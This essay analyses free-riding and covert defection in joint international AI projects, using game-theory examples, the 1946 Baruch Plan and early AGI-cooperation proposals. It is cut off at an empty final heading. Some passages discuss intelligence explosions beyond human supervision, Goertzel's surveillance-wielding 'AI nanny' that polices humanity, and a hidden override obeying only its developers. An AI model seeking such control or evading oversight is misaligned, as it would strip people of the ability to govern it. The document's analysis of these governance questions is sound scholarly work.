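# International joint development of advanced AI versus national programmes: free-riding and defection

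## What joint development means, and the two ways a partner can cheat

In international joint development of advanced AI, several governments fund, oversee and share the results of one AI research or development effort. Alternatively, each state can leave the work to private firms and regulate them, or run a national programme, meaning AI development that one state directs, funds or backs for its own advantage. Proposals for joint development usually borrow from older shared ventures such as CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. The usual objection is that partners will cheat, by enjoying the results while contributing less than their share (free-riding) or by breaking the terms to get ahead of the others (defection). Defection is most worrying when it is secret.

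### Who builds frontier AI, and what it costs

As of late 2026, private firms, most of them American or Chinese, do most of the work at the frontier, training models that match or exceed the current best. Few firms do this work because it is expensive. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argued that rising costs would soon rule out almost everyone except Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Amazon, the AI companies that get their computing power from such giants, and the Chinese equivalents of both. He estimated that a single frontier training run then cost $10–100 million, counting only the hardware's wear during the run, and closer to $1 billion in total. If the historical trend continued, he expected runs to cost $10–100 billion within a decade.

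Spending has risen steeply since. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the 2026 capital spending plans of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $720–740 billion. The four spent over $210 billion of that in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. The combined free cash flow of Google, Meta and Amazon fell to minus $45.2 billion that quarter, from $36.4 billion a year earlier, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a Russian-language summary of Financial Times reporting. These sums pay for data centres that serve many kinds of customers, so they don't show what one frontier model costs. But to keep up, a joint project would have to bid for the same chips and electricity.

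*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the argument for trying to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, then disputes it. The paper defines AGI as AI at least as good as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. According to this argument, AGI could automate most labour and speed up research, and the resulting economic and technological superiority would turn into military superiority. Whoever controlled AGI first would have a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that such a lead is easy to get, partly because a rival who falls behind can still steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centres. But even a modest chance of living under a rival's domination would make most states wary of commitments that restrict them.

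### From shared safety research to a single world project

Joint development comes in degrees. In a modest version, states share only safety research. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, sketch an AI Safety Project with its own engineers and computing power, which would study leading models by agreement with the firms that built them and look for ways to make them more reliable and harder to misuse. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites a similar collaboration between rivals, the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which the United States and the Soviet Union developed and tested seismic methods for checking a treaty on nuclear tests while they continued to compete in strategic weapons. The precedent is encouraging but narrow, because seismic monitoring reveals little about how to build a bomb, whereas researchers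 with full access to a frontier model could steal it.

A shared laboratory goes further, because the partners pool staff and "compute" (the processing power that trains and runs AI) in one institution. People call this a "CERN for AI", a phrase that covers several kinds of laboratory, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). It could lend compute to any large AI research project, work on public goods such as clean energy and medicine, concentrate on safety, or train frontier models itself. In every version, national and private work can continue outside the laboratory.

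In a coalition project, a group of allies trains frontier models together and keeps its rivals out. Belfield's version includes the United States, allied democracies and the leading Western companies. He considers a joint US-China project "neither feasible nor desirable".

In the most extreme form of joint development, a single world project builds frontier AI and everyone else has to stop. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) treats this as one possible way to end an international halt, in which the signatories start developing AI together while the original restrictions stay in force for all other actors. This would require perhaps unprecedented coordination. It would also give great leverage to any state whose membership was a condition for ending the halt, because that state could prolong the halt by refusing to join.

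Cheating matters more further along this scale. A state that doesn't pay for a safety laboratory costs the others some money, whereas one that runs a secret programme alongside a world monopoly might be the monopoly's only competitor.

Belfield argues that pooling would let a coalition spread hundreds of billions of dollars of borrowing over several national budgets, and that lenders may prefer several moderate loans to one enormous one. Partners also bring things that money can't quickly buy. Taiwan makes the most advanced chips, the Netherlands supplies the machines for making them, and Britain and Canada have AI talent. A project with a clear lead could take the time to test its models, whereas competitors in a close race have reason to skimp on safety (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built a formal model of this). Shared control also makes a surprise attack harder, because a leader planning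 one would have to get the allies' agreement in secret. Sastry and colleagues add that an international project could pause before its next phase if a member had serious worries about safety. But a coalition can count on having time to slow down only if no outsider is close behind, and it can't assume that if it excludes China.

However, committees are slow. The project may stall if every partner has a veto, and the largest funder can be outvoted if the majority decides. Belfield therefore expects Washington to keep the decisions for itself and consult the rest, which weakens the claim that control would be shared. More partners also mean more people who can leak. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist with British citizenship, passed secrets from the Manhattan Project to the Soviet Union, although Belfield notes that several Americans did so too. Sastry and colleagues worry that a "CERN for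 AI" could concentrate power by giving an international body far more authority than such bodies have had, and that in the worst case an oppressive government might capture it. They also concede that separate teams making different bets on safety might learn faster than one team. Belfield scores private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. The allied project comes first on five, second to the national project on security, and last on feasibility. These scores are Belfield's own judgements and are not based on measurements, and good scores elsewhere can't easily make up for coming last on feasibility.

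### Free-riding

Economists call something a public good if nobody can be excluded from its benefits and one person's use leaves no less for others. Published knowledge about how to make AI safe is a fair example. Ho and colleagues say safety may be underfunded by default for this reason.

For example, suppose ten equal states are each considering whether to pay $1 billion into a joint effort. Each $1 billion spent gives every state $0.3 billion in benefits, whether or not it paid, so it is worth $3 billion to the group. If all ten pay, each receives $3 billion in benefits, for a net gain of $2 billion. If one refuses, every state still receives $2.7 billion in benefits. The state that refused nets the full $2.7 billion, while the other nine net $1.7 billion each.

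A state gets back only 0.3 billion from its own billion, so it is 0.7 billion better off keeping the money, however many others pay. If all ten reason like this, nobody pays and everybody gets nothing, although each would have gained 2 billion if all had paid. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does best by cheating whatever the others do, but all are worse off if everyone cheats than if everyone cooperates.

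In practice the project might survive with only four partners paying. Each of the four would still net 0.2, which is better than having no project, while the other six would each get 1.2 without paying. If one of the four stopped paying, the remaining three would lose money and would presumably stop too. Each of the four therefore has a reason to keep paying and tolerate the free-riders, provided it believes the project would end if it stopped.

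The standard solution is to withhold the benefits from states that haven't contributed, which turns the public good into a club good. The tenth state then gains 2 by contributing and nothing by staying out, so it contributes. Even partial exclusion works, as long as an outsider can get less than about 74% of the benefits (2 divided by 2.7).

A club can still fail to form even though all ten states would benefit from being in it and none would want to leave. A state that joins when only two others have contributed gets back 0.9 for its contribution of 1, so it would rather wait. Joining is worthwhile only once at least three others have committed.

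Sastry and colleagues note that a supplier can refuse to deliver chips because they are physical, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are much harder to keep from others. A joint project could withhold its model from non-members by keeping it on its own servers and letting only members use it remotely. That works only until somebody copies the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum judged in 2025 that AI companies could not stop a well-resourced state from stealing their weights.

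Ho and colleagues suggest that the project publish its safety findings for everyone and license its commercially valuable inventions cheaply to members to encourage states to join. They also raise the possibility of offering access to the technology as a reward for accepting stricter rules on AI. These ideas are reasonable, but they leave out what may be the largest benefit of a careful project, which is preventing a catastrophe. Nobody can withhold that benefit from a state that declined to contribute.

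### Covert defection

A free-rider costs its partners money, but the other partners may lose their independence if a state runs a covert programme, a hidden national project that it has promised not to run.

Suppose, again purely for illustration, that a share in joint success is worth 50 to a state and sole victory is worth 100. If the partners catch the state cheating, it ends up with 10. Loyalty brings 50. Write *p* for the chance that the partners catch a cheat in time. Cheating then brings, on average,

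10*p* + 100(1 − *p*) = 100 − 90*p*.

This is no better than 50 once *p* reaches 5/9, or about 56%. If detection is less likely than that, a state that cares only about its expected payoff will cheat.

A rushed secret project may skip tests. If an undetected project has a 30% chance of ending in a catastrophe worth 0, the average value of cheating undetected falls from 100 to 70. Cheating is then worth 70 − 60*p* on average, and the threshold falls to 1/3. If the risk were 50%, cheating would bring no advantage even with no chance of detection.

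This only works if the government considering cheating believes the risk is real. A government that trusts its own scientists to avoid disaster will estimate the risk as near zero, so its threshold is still 5/9. A catastrophe would also harm its partners, who had no say in taking the risk.

The terms of the deal matter as much as the danger does. Without the catastrophe, raising the value of the joint share from 50 to 70 again lowers the threshold to 1/3. Lenient punishment raises the threshold. If a state keeps 40 after its partners catch it cheating, they would have to catch five cheats out of six. A project that shares its gains generously can therefore rely on weaker inspections than one whose leading member keeps most of the benefits.

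All these figures hold only if the partners discover a defection in time. The relevant measure is breakout time, which is how long a defecting state needs to gain a decisive lead once it starts breaking the rules. Inspectors who find a secret data centre after that are too late, even if their overall detection rate is high.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, build timing into a similar model. They study agreements in which AI chips carry a built-in processor that can prove what the chip has been doing. In their model the other side always finds out eventually and then starts racing as well, so what varies is the head start. They set the value of continued cooperation at 1. If *W* is the value of winning the race, *d* the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and *q* the chance that the first to defect goes on to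 win, then cooperation is stable when

*W* × (1 − *d*) × *q* < 1.

Rapid detection keeps *q* close to one half, because the other side can respond before the cheater is far ahead. With *W* at 1.5 and *d* at 10%, cooperation holds as long as *q* is below 0.74, so a state would need odds of roughly three to one before cheating looked rational. Aarne and Petrie consider such odds unlikely under good verification, but they acknowledge that the result is fragile. Raising *W* to 2 lowers the limit to about 0.56, only slightly above one half.

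Aarne and Petrie's model gives losing the race the same value as catastrophe, 0. They admit that a state would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI, which makes cheating somewhat more tempting than their numbers suggest. They also write that cooperation is stable whatever the head start once *d* exceeds 1/*W*, but the correct threshold from their inequality is 1 − 1/*W*. For a prize of 1.5, the threshold should be one third instead of two thirds, so they are too pessimistic. For any prize above 2, their threshold is too low, which makes agreements look safer than they are.

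### Cheating because the others might

Even a state that prefers cooperation may cheat if it expects its partners to. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag together or each catch a hare alone. Every hunter would rather share the stag, but one who waits for it while the others chase hares gets nothing.

Whether an AI race is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt depends on how much a state gains by racing when the other does not. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model the view they oppose as a prisoner's dilemma between two states, then revise the payoffs to reflect their doubts about decisive advantage. The last column below is an illustrative variation on their figures.

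| What the two states do | The racing view | Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's revision | An assurance game (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 each | 3 each | 3 each |
| One races alone | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 3 for the racer, 0 for the other | 2 for the racer, 0 for the other |
| Both race | 2 each | 1 each | 1 each |

On the racing view, a state does better by racing whatever the other does (4 beats 3, and 2 beats 0). In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's revision, racing and restraint tie at 3 if the rival holds back, and racing beats restraint by 1 to 0 if the rival races. They say racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but this is true only in the strict sense. A state never does worse by racing and sometimes does better, so a cautious government would still race.

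An assurance game also requires that racing alone be worse than holding back together, for instance because a rushed project is dangerous even for the winner. With the payoffs in the last column, each state does best by matching what the other does, so its choice depends on how much it trusts the other to hold back. A state that sees a 60% chance of its rival holding back expects 1.8 from restraint and 1.6 from racing, so it holds back. If it has the same preferences but sees only a 40% chance, it expects 1.2 from restraint and 1.4 from racing, so it races.

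Much of the dispute over joint development is about whether states face a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. In a prisoner's dilemma, good intentions and frank conversation achieve nothing unless something also changes the payoffs, by withholding benefits or by making detection and punishment likely enough. In an assurance game, credible information about what the other side is doing can be sufficient. Inspections are useful in both because they deter states that want to cheat and reassure those that don't. Ho and colleagues observe that some states may refuse to join a high-stakes agreement because they fear secret violations by others, but may also fear that inspectors will pass their secrets to an adversary.

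The belief that a race is inevitable can also bring one about. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if it is *certain* that its rival will race no matter what, but they deny that any state is ever certain of this. They argue that a state that starts racing helps convince its rival that restraint is hopeless.

Sastry and colleagues propose to build trust in small steps. Each partner contributes a little, checks whether the others match it, and then either contributes more or, if it has concerns, withholds its next payment. As the contributions grow, a partner is less likely to be able to afford a hidden project of similar size. How well this works depends on how much each partner could spend in total. Four American companies plan to invest more than $700 billion in a single year, so if Washington contributed a few billion dollars, Beijing would learn almost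 nothing about what else the United States was building.

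## The Baruch Plan of 1946: an international monopoly on atomic energy

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed that an international authority take over the world's dangerous nuclear activities. The United States offered to give up its own bombs at the end of the process. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) studies the episode for lessons about technologies such as AI, and calls it a rare moment when great powers seriously discussed how to avoid an arms race and influential people in the leading country considered giving up its monopoly.

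### Ownership in place of inspection

The plan began with five consultants who spent just over seven weeks in early 1946 working out how international control might function. David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority (a federal electricity company), chaired the group. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, led the technical thinking. The other three were business executives. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) is better known as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, after Lilienthal and Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state whose committee had asked for it.

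The Acheson–Lilienthal Report, on which the Baruch Plan was based, argued that inspections would fail if every country ran its own nuclear industry. A plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs, so inspectors would have to judge what a government meant to do with a plant it was entitled to own. Their warning would also come late, because a government that decided to cheat would already have the mines, plants and trained staff.

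The board proposed instead that a United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, should own and run every activity with a military use. It would mine and refine the raw materials, produce the fissionable material (the kind that can sustain a chain reaction) and operate its own reactors. It would also do research on weapons, so that it knew as much about them as any state that cheated. States could still do research and run power stations under the Authority's licence and inspection, using fuel it supplied.

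Under an international monopoly, cheating would be much easier to recognise, because any national uranium mine or separation plant would be a violation whatever its purpose. The warning would also come earlier. The Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, took about three and a half years from Roosevelt's authorisation in December 1941 to the first test in July 1945. A government with no mines or plants would have to repeat much of that work in secret, while one that already ran a nuclear industry would only have to divert its output.

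Even under international ownership, inspectors would have to look for hidden mines and plants, so governments would have to let foreigners travel and search. The search would be easier, though, because any national mine they found would be illegal.

A government could also seize what the Authority had built on its soil. To guard against this, the board proposed spreading the plants across countries in a "strategic balance". Suppose the Authority had ten equal plants, two in each of five countries. A government that seized its two would control a fifth of the world's capacity, and the other four could respond by seizing theirs, which would restart the race with no country far ahead.

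This was a bigger concession for the United States than for anyone else. A plant in the Soviet Union would have brought Moscow closer to a bomb than it was in 1946. The board admitted that its plan would probably end the American monopoly sooner, but insisted that this was "only acceleration" of something inevitable (*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, reproduced by Atomic Archive).

The board wrongly believed that the Authority could "denature" fuel, making it unusable in a bomb, and then safely supply it to national power stations. Within two weeks of publication, General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, had gathered some of the project's leading scientists to review the claim, according to a press notice in the Department of State's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). Zaidi and Dafoe say that denaturing is impossible. Without denaturing, national power stations would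 have held potential bomb material, and the board would have had to redraw its line between safe and dangerous activities.

### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American position at the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants and rewrote their plan. On 14 June 1946 he told the commission that it faced "a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005).

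The consultants had relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment, according to a history by Los Alamos National Laboratory. Baruch wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, possibly including atomic attack. Each permanent member of the UN Security Council could veto its decisions, so the Soviet Union could have blocked any punishment of itself. Baruch's plan would therefore have abolished the veto on atomic matters.

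Baruch also narrowed what the Authority would own, leaving much of the mining and refining to private companies under its supervision. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that he wanted to protect business, but the change undermined the consultants' main idea. Illegal mines would be harder to spot among legal private ones, and inspectors would again have to check what people were doing with plants they were allowed to run.

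The order of the steps mattered most to Moscow. Baruch wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States kept its bombs until the end. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this as a "hidden U.S. veto", because Washington could learn what the Soviet Union had and then abandon the process, losing little. Henry Wallace, the American secretary of commerce, made the same complaint at the time, pointing out that the Soviet Union's only two bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its uranium deposits and of its scientific progress, and that Baruch was asking it to give up both first.

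Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order on 19 June. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones, which only the United States had, within three months of the treaty taking effect. One UN committee would organise the exchange of atomic information and another would monitor compliance. Each state would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay. The United States would therefore have disarmed before a working system of control existed, and it would have had to rely on the Soviet government to prosecute Soviet violators.

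Each side wanted the other to go first, but only the American concession could be reversed. If the United States had given up its bombs, its scientists would still have known how to rebuild them. Once the Soviet Union had revealed the locations of its mines and factories, it could not have taken the information back, and the Americans could have used it to pick targets. Soviet leaders had grounds to fear this, because several American generals favoured a preventive war, and Zaidi and Dafoe note that American planners in the late 1940s struggled to choose targets because they knew so little about Soviet facilities.

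Baruch nevertheless spent much of his effort on the veto. Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought the veto was irrelevant. If a great power broke the treaty, the only serious sanction would be the threat of war, and the other signatories could go to war without a Security Council vote. By then Baruch had told the American public so often that the veto was vital that he would have found it hard to back down.

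### From the vote to the Soviet test

According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the US administration had lost hope by mid-1946 and was negotiating for propaganda purposes. The Soviet Union also wanted propaganda, along with any technical information it could get. In October Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, arrived in New York sounding conciliatory, then shocked American officials by attacking both the plan and Baruch personally at the UN. On 30 December the commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, which everyone understood as a veto.

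According to the forum post *you need to know about the baruch plan* (2026), the opportunity ended with the first Soviet test in 1949. If Zaidi and Dafoe are right about the mood in mid-1946, it had ended three years earlier, and what followed was mostly an argument about who was to blame.

After Hiroshima, Stalin had committed the Soviet Union fully to building a bomb, and work continued throughout the talks. The first Soviet reactor started up on 25 December 1946, five days before the vote. Stalin had decided to copy the American method, and spies such as Klaus Fuchs gave his scientists a good deal of information about it. The Americans also helped inadvertently by publishing the Smyth Report, a semi-technical account of the Manhattan Project, in August 1945. They published it partly because Groves wanted to justify the expense and define what people could discuss openly. The Soviet secret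 police printed 30,000 copies in Russian. Groves cut a passage about an unexpected reactor problem from the second edition, but Soviet readers noticed the omission when they compared the two editions.

Many American officials overestimated how long their lead would last. In September 1944 two senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, warned that other countries could catch up within four years. Groves and many others expected it to take far longer because they believed the Soviet Union lacked good uranium ore and the industry to process it. One American war plan assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, which surprised most American intelligence officers and military planners.

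The secret Soviet project shows that a rival with a large intelligence effort could misjudge an enormous industrial project when it had no access on the ground. The historian Vladislav Zubok, whom Zaidi and Dafoe cite, estimates that the Soviet programme cost more in absolute terms than the American one. The project wasn't defection, because no agreement was in force, so it can't show whether the Atomic Development Authority would have caught a country that cheated.

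### How Washington cut off its ally

Britain had started the first concerted bomb programme but paused it because the war left it short of resources. It sent its experts to join the Manhattan Project, in which it was a junior partner. At Quebec in August 1943 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that neither country would use the bomb against the other, and that neither would use it against anyone else or pass information about it to third parties without the other's consent. In September 1944 they signed a further note promising that full collaboration would continue after the defeat of Japan unless both governments decided to end it.

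The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, usually called the McMahon Act after its Senate sponsor, ended wartime atomic cooperation with Britain by cutting off the flow of atomic information to other countries. Truman signed it on 1 August, during Baruch's negotiations. Most of those who voted for the act knew nothing about the two wartime agreements with Britain, which were secret. News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, which had recruited the British physicist Alan Nunn May, had also hardened opinion against sharing. Klaus Fuchs, a Soviet spy who had come to Los Alamos with the British mission, did far more damage, but the Americans didn't learn about him until years later.

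The act allowed exchanges of information on industrial uses to resume once Congress was satisfied that effective international safeguards existed. Britain's access therefore depended partly on an agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, which they failed to reach. In January 1947 a small group of British ministers secretly decided to build a bomb. Britain tested one in October 1952 and resumed close nuclear cooperation with the United States in 1958.

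The clearest case of defection in this history came when the United States, the leading partner in the alliance, openly cut off atomic cooperation with Britain by passing the McMahon Act in 1946. Britain had contributed its early research and its best people at the start, but hoped to receive most of the benefits after the war. By then the Americans had what they needed, and Britain had little left to withhold. A junior partner in a joint AI project would be in a similar position if it handed over its researchers and data in return for access to a model that did not yet exist.

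Britain still got a bomb after the cut-off, but it had to duplicate work that the two countries had already done together. Moscow could also conclude that if Congress could undo a president's promise to Britain, a promise to the Soviet Union to give up American bombs at the last stage of a long process was worth even less.

### Why the plan failed

One explanation for the plan's failure is that the American and Soviet governments had stopped trusting each other. They were quarrelling over Poland, Romania, Germany and Iran, and the discovery of Soviet spying added to the mistrust, though historians disagree about how much it changed American policy. Truman's decision to end wartime aid to the Soviet Union may have hardened attitudes in Moscow. But mistrust can't be a complete explanation, since they still distrusted each other deeply when they signed agreements limiting their nuclear arms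 in 1972. By then each could count the other's missile silos from satellites, without sending inspectors.

Others blame the offer. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) cites a 2025 study for the RAND research institute in which Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to cement American dominance. Some historians go further and call Baruch's version an obvious propaganda ploy. But the foreword to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan*, published as Washington prepared for a second round of arms talks with Moscow, calls the plan a serious attempt. Both views may be partly right, because the consultants were sincere about their plan, but Baruch would support only a deal in which the United States gave up little.

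The offer was certainly lopsided, but historians think Stalin was unlikely to accept any form of international control. He opposed foreign inspection missions on Soviet soil, and any version of the Authority would have needed them to search for hidden mines. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

Many American officials were not keen on the plan either. They thought they needed the bomb to protect Western Europe, because the United States had sent most of its soldiers home and the Soviet army was much larger. They were also too sure of their lead to fear an arms race.

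Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the plan's failure was "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it. They stress that inspections thorough enough to rule out a secret programme would have made the Soviet Union feel exposed to attack, a problem that better diplomacy could not have removed. Success would have required very different circumstances, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or a rough equality of power between the two countries.

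This explanation is the most convincing, but the evidence for it is thin. Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones, and that a single case can't show how often such plans fail. Nobody proposed the consultants' original version to Moscow. It would probably have failed too, but if Stalin had refused it, historians would have learned more about him than they did from his refusal of Baruch's version.

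### What carries over to AI

Zaidi and Dafoe's most hopeful lesson is that extreme proposals can become official policy when a technology is highly disruptive and international politics is already in crisis. Hatz notes that Emery-Xu and colleagues have since revived the consultants' idea of international control, this time for AI. The MAGIC proposal, which TIME published in 2023, would likewise permit one advanced AI project and ban all others.

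Zaidi and Dafoe also find that support for international control can be shallow. Hard-headed people may back it, and their support may even be necessary to get it adopted, but Baruch's team dropped it once the Soviet Union rejected their terms. Negotiating also risks leaking secrets, offending allies excluded from the talks, and raising public hopes that politicians then have to disappoint.

According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues warn that a rival won't see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's technological lead. This warning applies to any American plan for a joint AI project that invites China to open its laboratories first. Boudreaux and colleagues contrast the Baruch Plan with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which they think became possible only after the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. They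 doubt that the major powers will agree on AI before sharing some idea of what a stable balance would look like.

Such a balance may never arrive with AI. Once a country can be sure of striking back after a nuclear attack, more bombs add little, whereas Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which better AI stops being worth having. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that a country either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't, and even an old, crude one matters enormously, but the strategic value of AI rises by degrees. That makes it harder to say which activities are dangerous enough for an international body to take over.

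In 1946 the US government controlled the plants at Hanford and Oak Ridge and could have transferred them to an international authority. Private companies own most of today's frontier data centres and models, so a government would have to buy or seize them before it could do the same.

The consultants' plan also depended on uranium, because nobody could make a bomb without ore, and the Authority would own the mines. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent for AI because few companies can make them, but Hatz notes that they aren't radioactive and are harder to detect. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, thinks nuclear-style governance could suit AI if it poses serious risks, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that others can monitor. Frontier training meets the resource condition for now.

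A finished AI model may be difficult for an international authority to monopolise. Once a developer releases a model openly, others can copy it at almost no cost, and according to an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, users can cheaply remove its safeguards with a little more training. Even an authority that owned every large data centre could not control copies already in circulation.

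Copying also undermines the consultants' idea of spreading plants across countries. A government that seized a reactor would have gained only that reactor, and its neighbours would have known, whereas a government that copied the weights from a data centre on its soil would have the whole project's best model, and its partners might not notice. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, observe that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so rival governments are likely to disagree about who is ahead. Spreading data centres evenly would reassure the partners only if they believed that nobody had a better model elsewhere.

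## Early proposals for a joint AGI project, 2009–2017

From about 2009, a handful of writers asked whether states would race to build AGI and whether they could agree not to. Nearly all compared AI with nuclear weapons. Several wanted states to cooperate, but none wrote a plan as detailed as the one for international control of atomic energy that Lilienthal's consultants produced in seven weeks in 1946.

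### Whether anyone could check

Much of the debate concerned an "intelligence explosion". Once AI can do AI research as well as people, it may design better AI, which then designs still better AI, until progress is too fast for people to supervise. Some authors wanted governments to slow the field down so that researchers had time to make the machines safe. Others replied that the work would move to countries that didn't slow down, and pointed to the failures of nuclear non-proliferation. Shulman (2009) asked in *Arms control and intelligence explosions* how far the nuclear comparison holds.

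Shulman and Armstrong (2011) argued that states had more to gain from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons, but would find AI harder to control. A country slightly behind in ordinary military technology can still deter an attack with its older weapons. In an intelligence explosion, a few months' lead might amount to many generations of technology, enough for the leader to disarm its nuclear-armed rivals safely. The first five nuclear powers tested their bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, so gaps of months or years are plausible. AI might also cause a catastrophe during its development, a risk everyone would share even though the winner would take most of the gains.

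The difficulty was inspection. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and large specialised equipment, but AI research needs only skilled people and computers, so inspectors would have to monitor scientists and machines all over each country. They would also have to detect violations quickly, because other states can punish a nuclear violator afterwards, but a state that had secretly set off an intelligence explosion might be strong enough to ignore their sanctions.

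Shulman and Armstrong hoped for an agreement that allowed "more controlled AI development" and shared the benefits among all powers. They didn't say whether the powers would build AI in one laboratory or separately under common rules. They also suggested that if an early AI system gave some powers a decisive advantage without causing a catastrophe, those powers could enforce safety rules on everyone else. But Shulman and Armstrong also warned that a national monopoly might end in permanent totalitarianism. Rendall and colleagues mention a milder possibility, that AGI could help states monitor arms control agreements.

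McGinnis (2010), a law professor at Northwestern University, thought the inspection problem was fatal. In *Accelerating AI*, he argued that few groups other than states could afford to build a nuclear bomb, whereas people could do AI research "in a garage". He added that there were many routes to AGI and that scientists could not predict which discoveries would matter. He called verification of a global ban a "nonstarter" and doubted that a government could enforce one even on its own residents.

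McGinnis wanted the United States to fund civilian research into "friendly AI", AI that would not decide on its own to harm people. Panels of computer and cognitive scientists would choose the projects, as the National Institutes of Health does in medicine. The programme would start small and grow if it worked. He preferred grants to prizes because the government could not define friendly AI well enough to know who had won. If the resulting systems kept a lead in computing power, they could help find ways to prevent dangers from other people's AI.

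McGinnis's proposal is for a national programme with no partners, so it avoids the usual free-riding problem. He argued that the United States gains so much from world peace and prosperity that it has reason to bear the cost of maintaining them, even though other countries benefit too. In the ten-state example, this would be like one state getting back more than the billion it spends. That state wouldn't need the others to contribute money, but it would still need them to refrain from projects of their own. McGinnis had ruled out verification, so he had no way to ensure this, and his answer to a secret foreign project was to stay ahead of it.

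McGinnis's example of AI development in a garage is out of date, because a frontier training run now costs far too much for that. He limited his claim about enforcement to the technology of his day, but it still applies to new algorithms, which a researcher can work out on modest equipment, memorize and take abroad.

### The AI nanny and other ways to end the race

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who ran two software companies, suggested that an AGI should do the policing, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a huge force of robots. It would be roughly as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes. It would help to abolish disease and scarcity, and prevent people from developing technologies that threatened its work. Within 200 years it would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI, which Goertzel hoped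 people would by then know how to build well.

Goertzel conceded that installing the nanny would "sort of" require a world government. Either one party would switch it on without asking the rest, or the most powerful governments would have to cooperate more closely than they did in 2011. He expected cooperation to become easier once leaders grasped the danger. He did not think it would work for one country to stop alone, because if the United States gave up AI research, China and Russia would probably treat it as an opportunity.

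Once it was running, the nanny would use its surveillance to find secret programmes and its robots to shut them down. The dangerous period comes before that, when nobody has these powers. A reader of the essay objected that someone else might finish a rival AGI while the careful team was still building the nanny.

The developers might also cheat by hiding an override that made the machine obey only them. Goertzel replied that they would have a reason not to install one, because rivals who suspected it might capture and torture them to get the password. But rivals might do that whether or not the override existed. His better answer was that an open, international and democratic project would make a hidden override less likely. If engineers from several countries can read the code, each country has some protection against the others.

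According to the Alignment Forum's reference entry *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected that making a nanny AI safe would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of making a friendly AI. If they are right, a nanny AI couldn't give researchers more time to solve those problems, because they would have to solve them before building it.

Daniel Dewey, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, pointed out that the danger accumulates as long as people keep starting AI projects. If each project had a 5% chance of ending in catastrophe, the world would have only about a 36% chance of surviving twenty projects. A joint project that succeeded safely would therefore not be enough unless it also stopped later dangerous projects.

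Dewey's list of strategies for ending this period of risk included international coordination, an AI that governs on its own authority, a project that uses AI to gain a decisive position, and some other decisive technology. A single government could attempt any of the last three alone and exclude everyone else. In his slides *What could we do about intelligence explosion*, Dewey also asked how reliably anyone could predict, prevent or contain an explosion in its early stages. A joint project would need to do this well, since its members can't respond in time to a secret programme that takes off without warning.

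### Cooperation before the race starts

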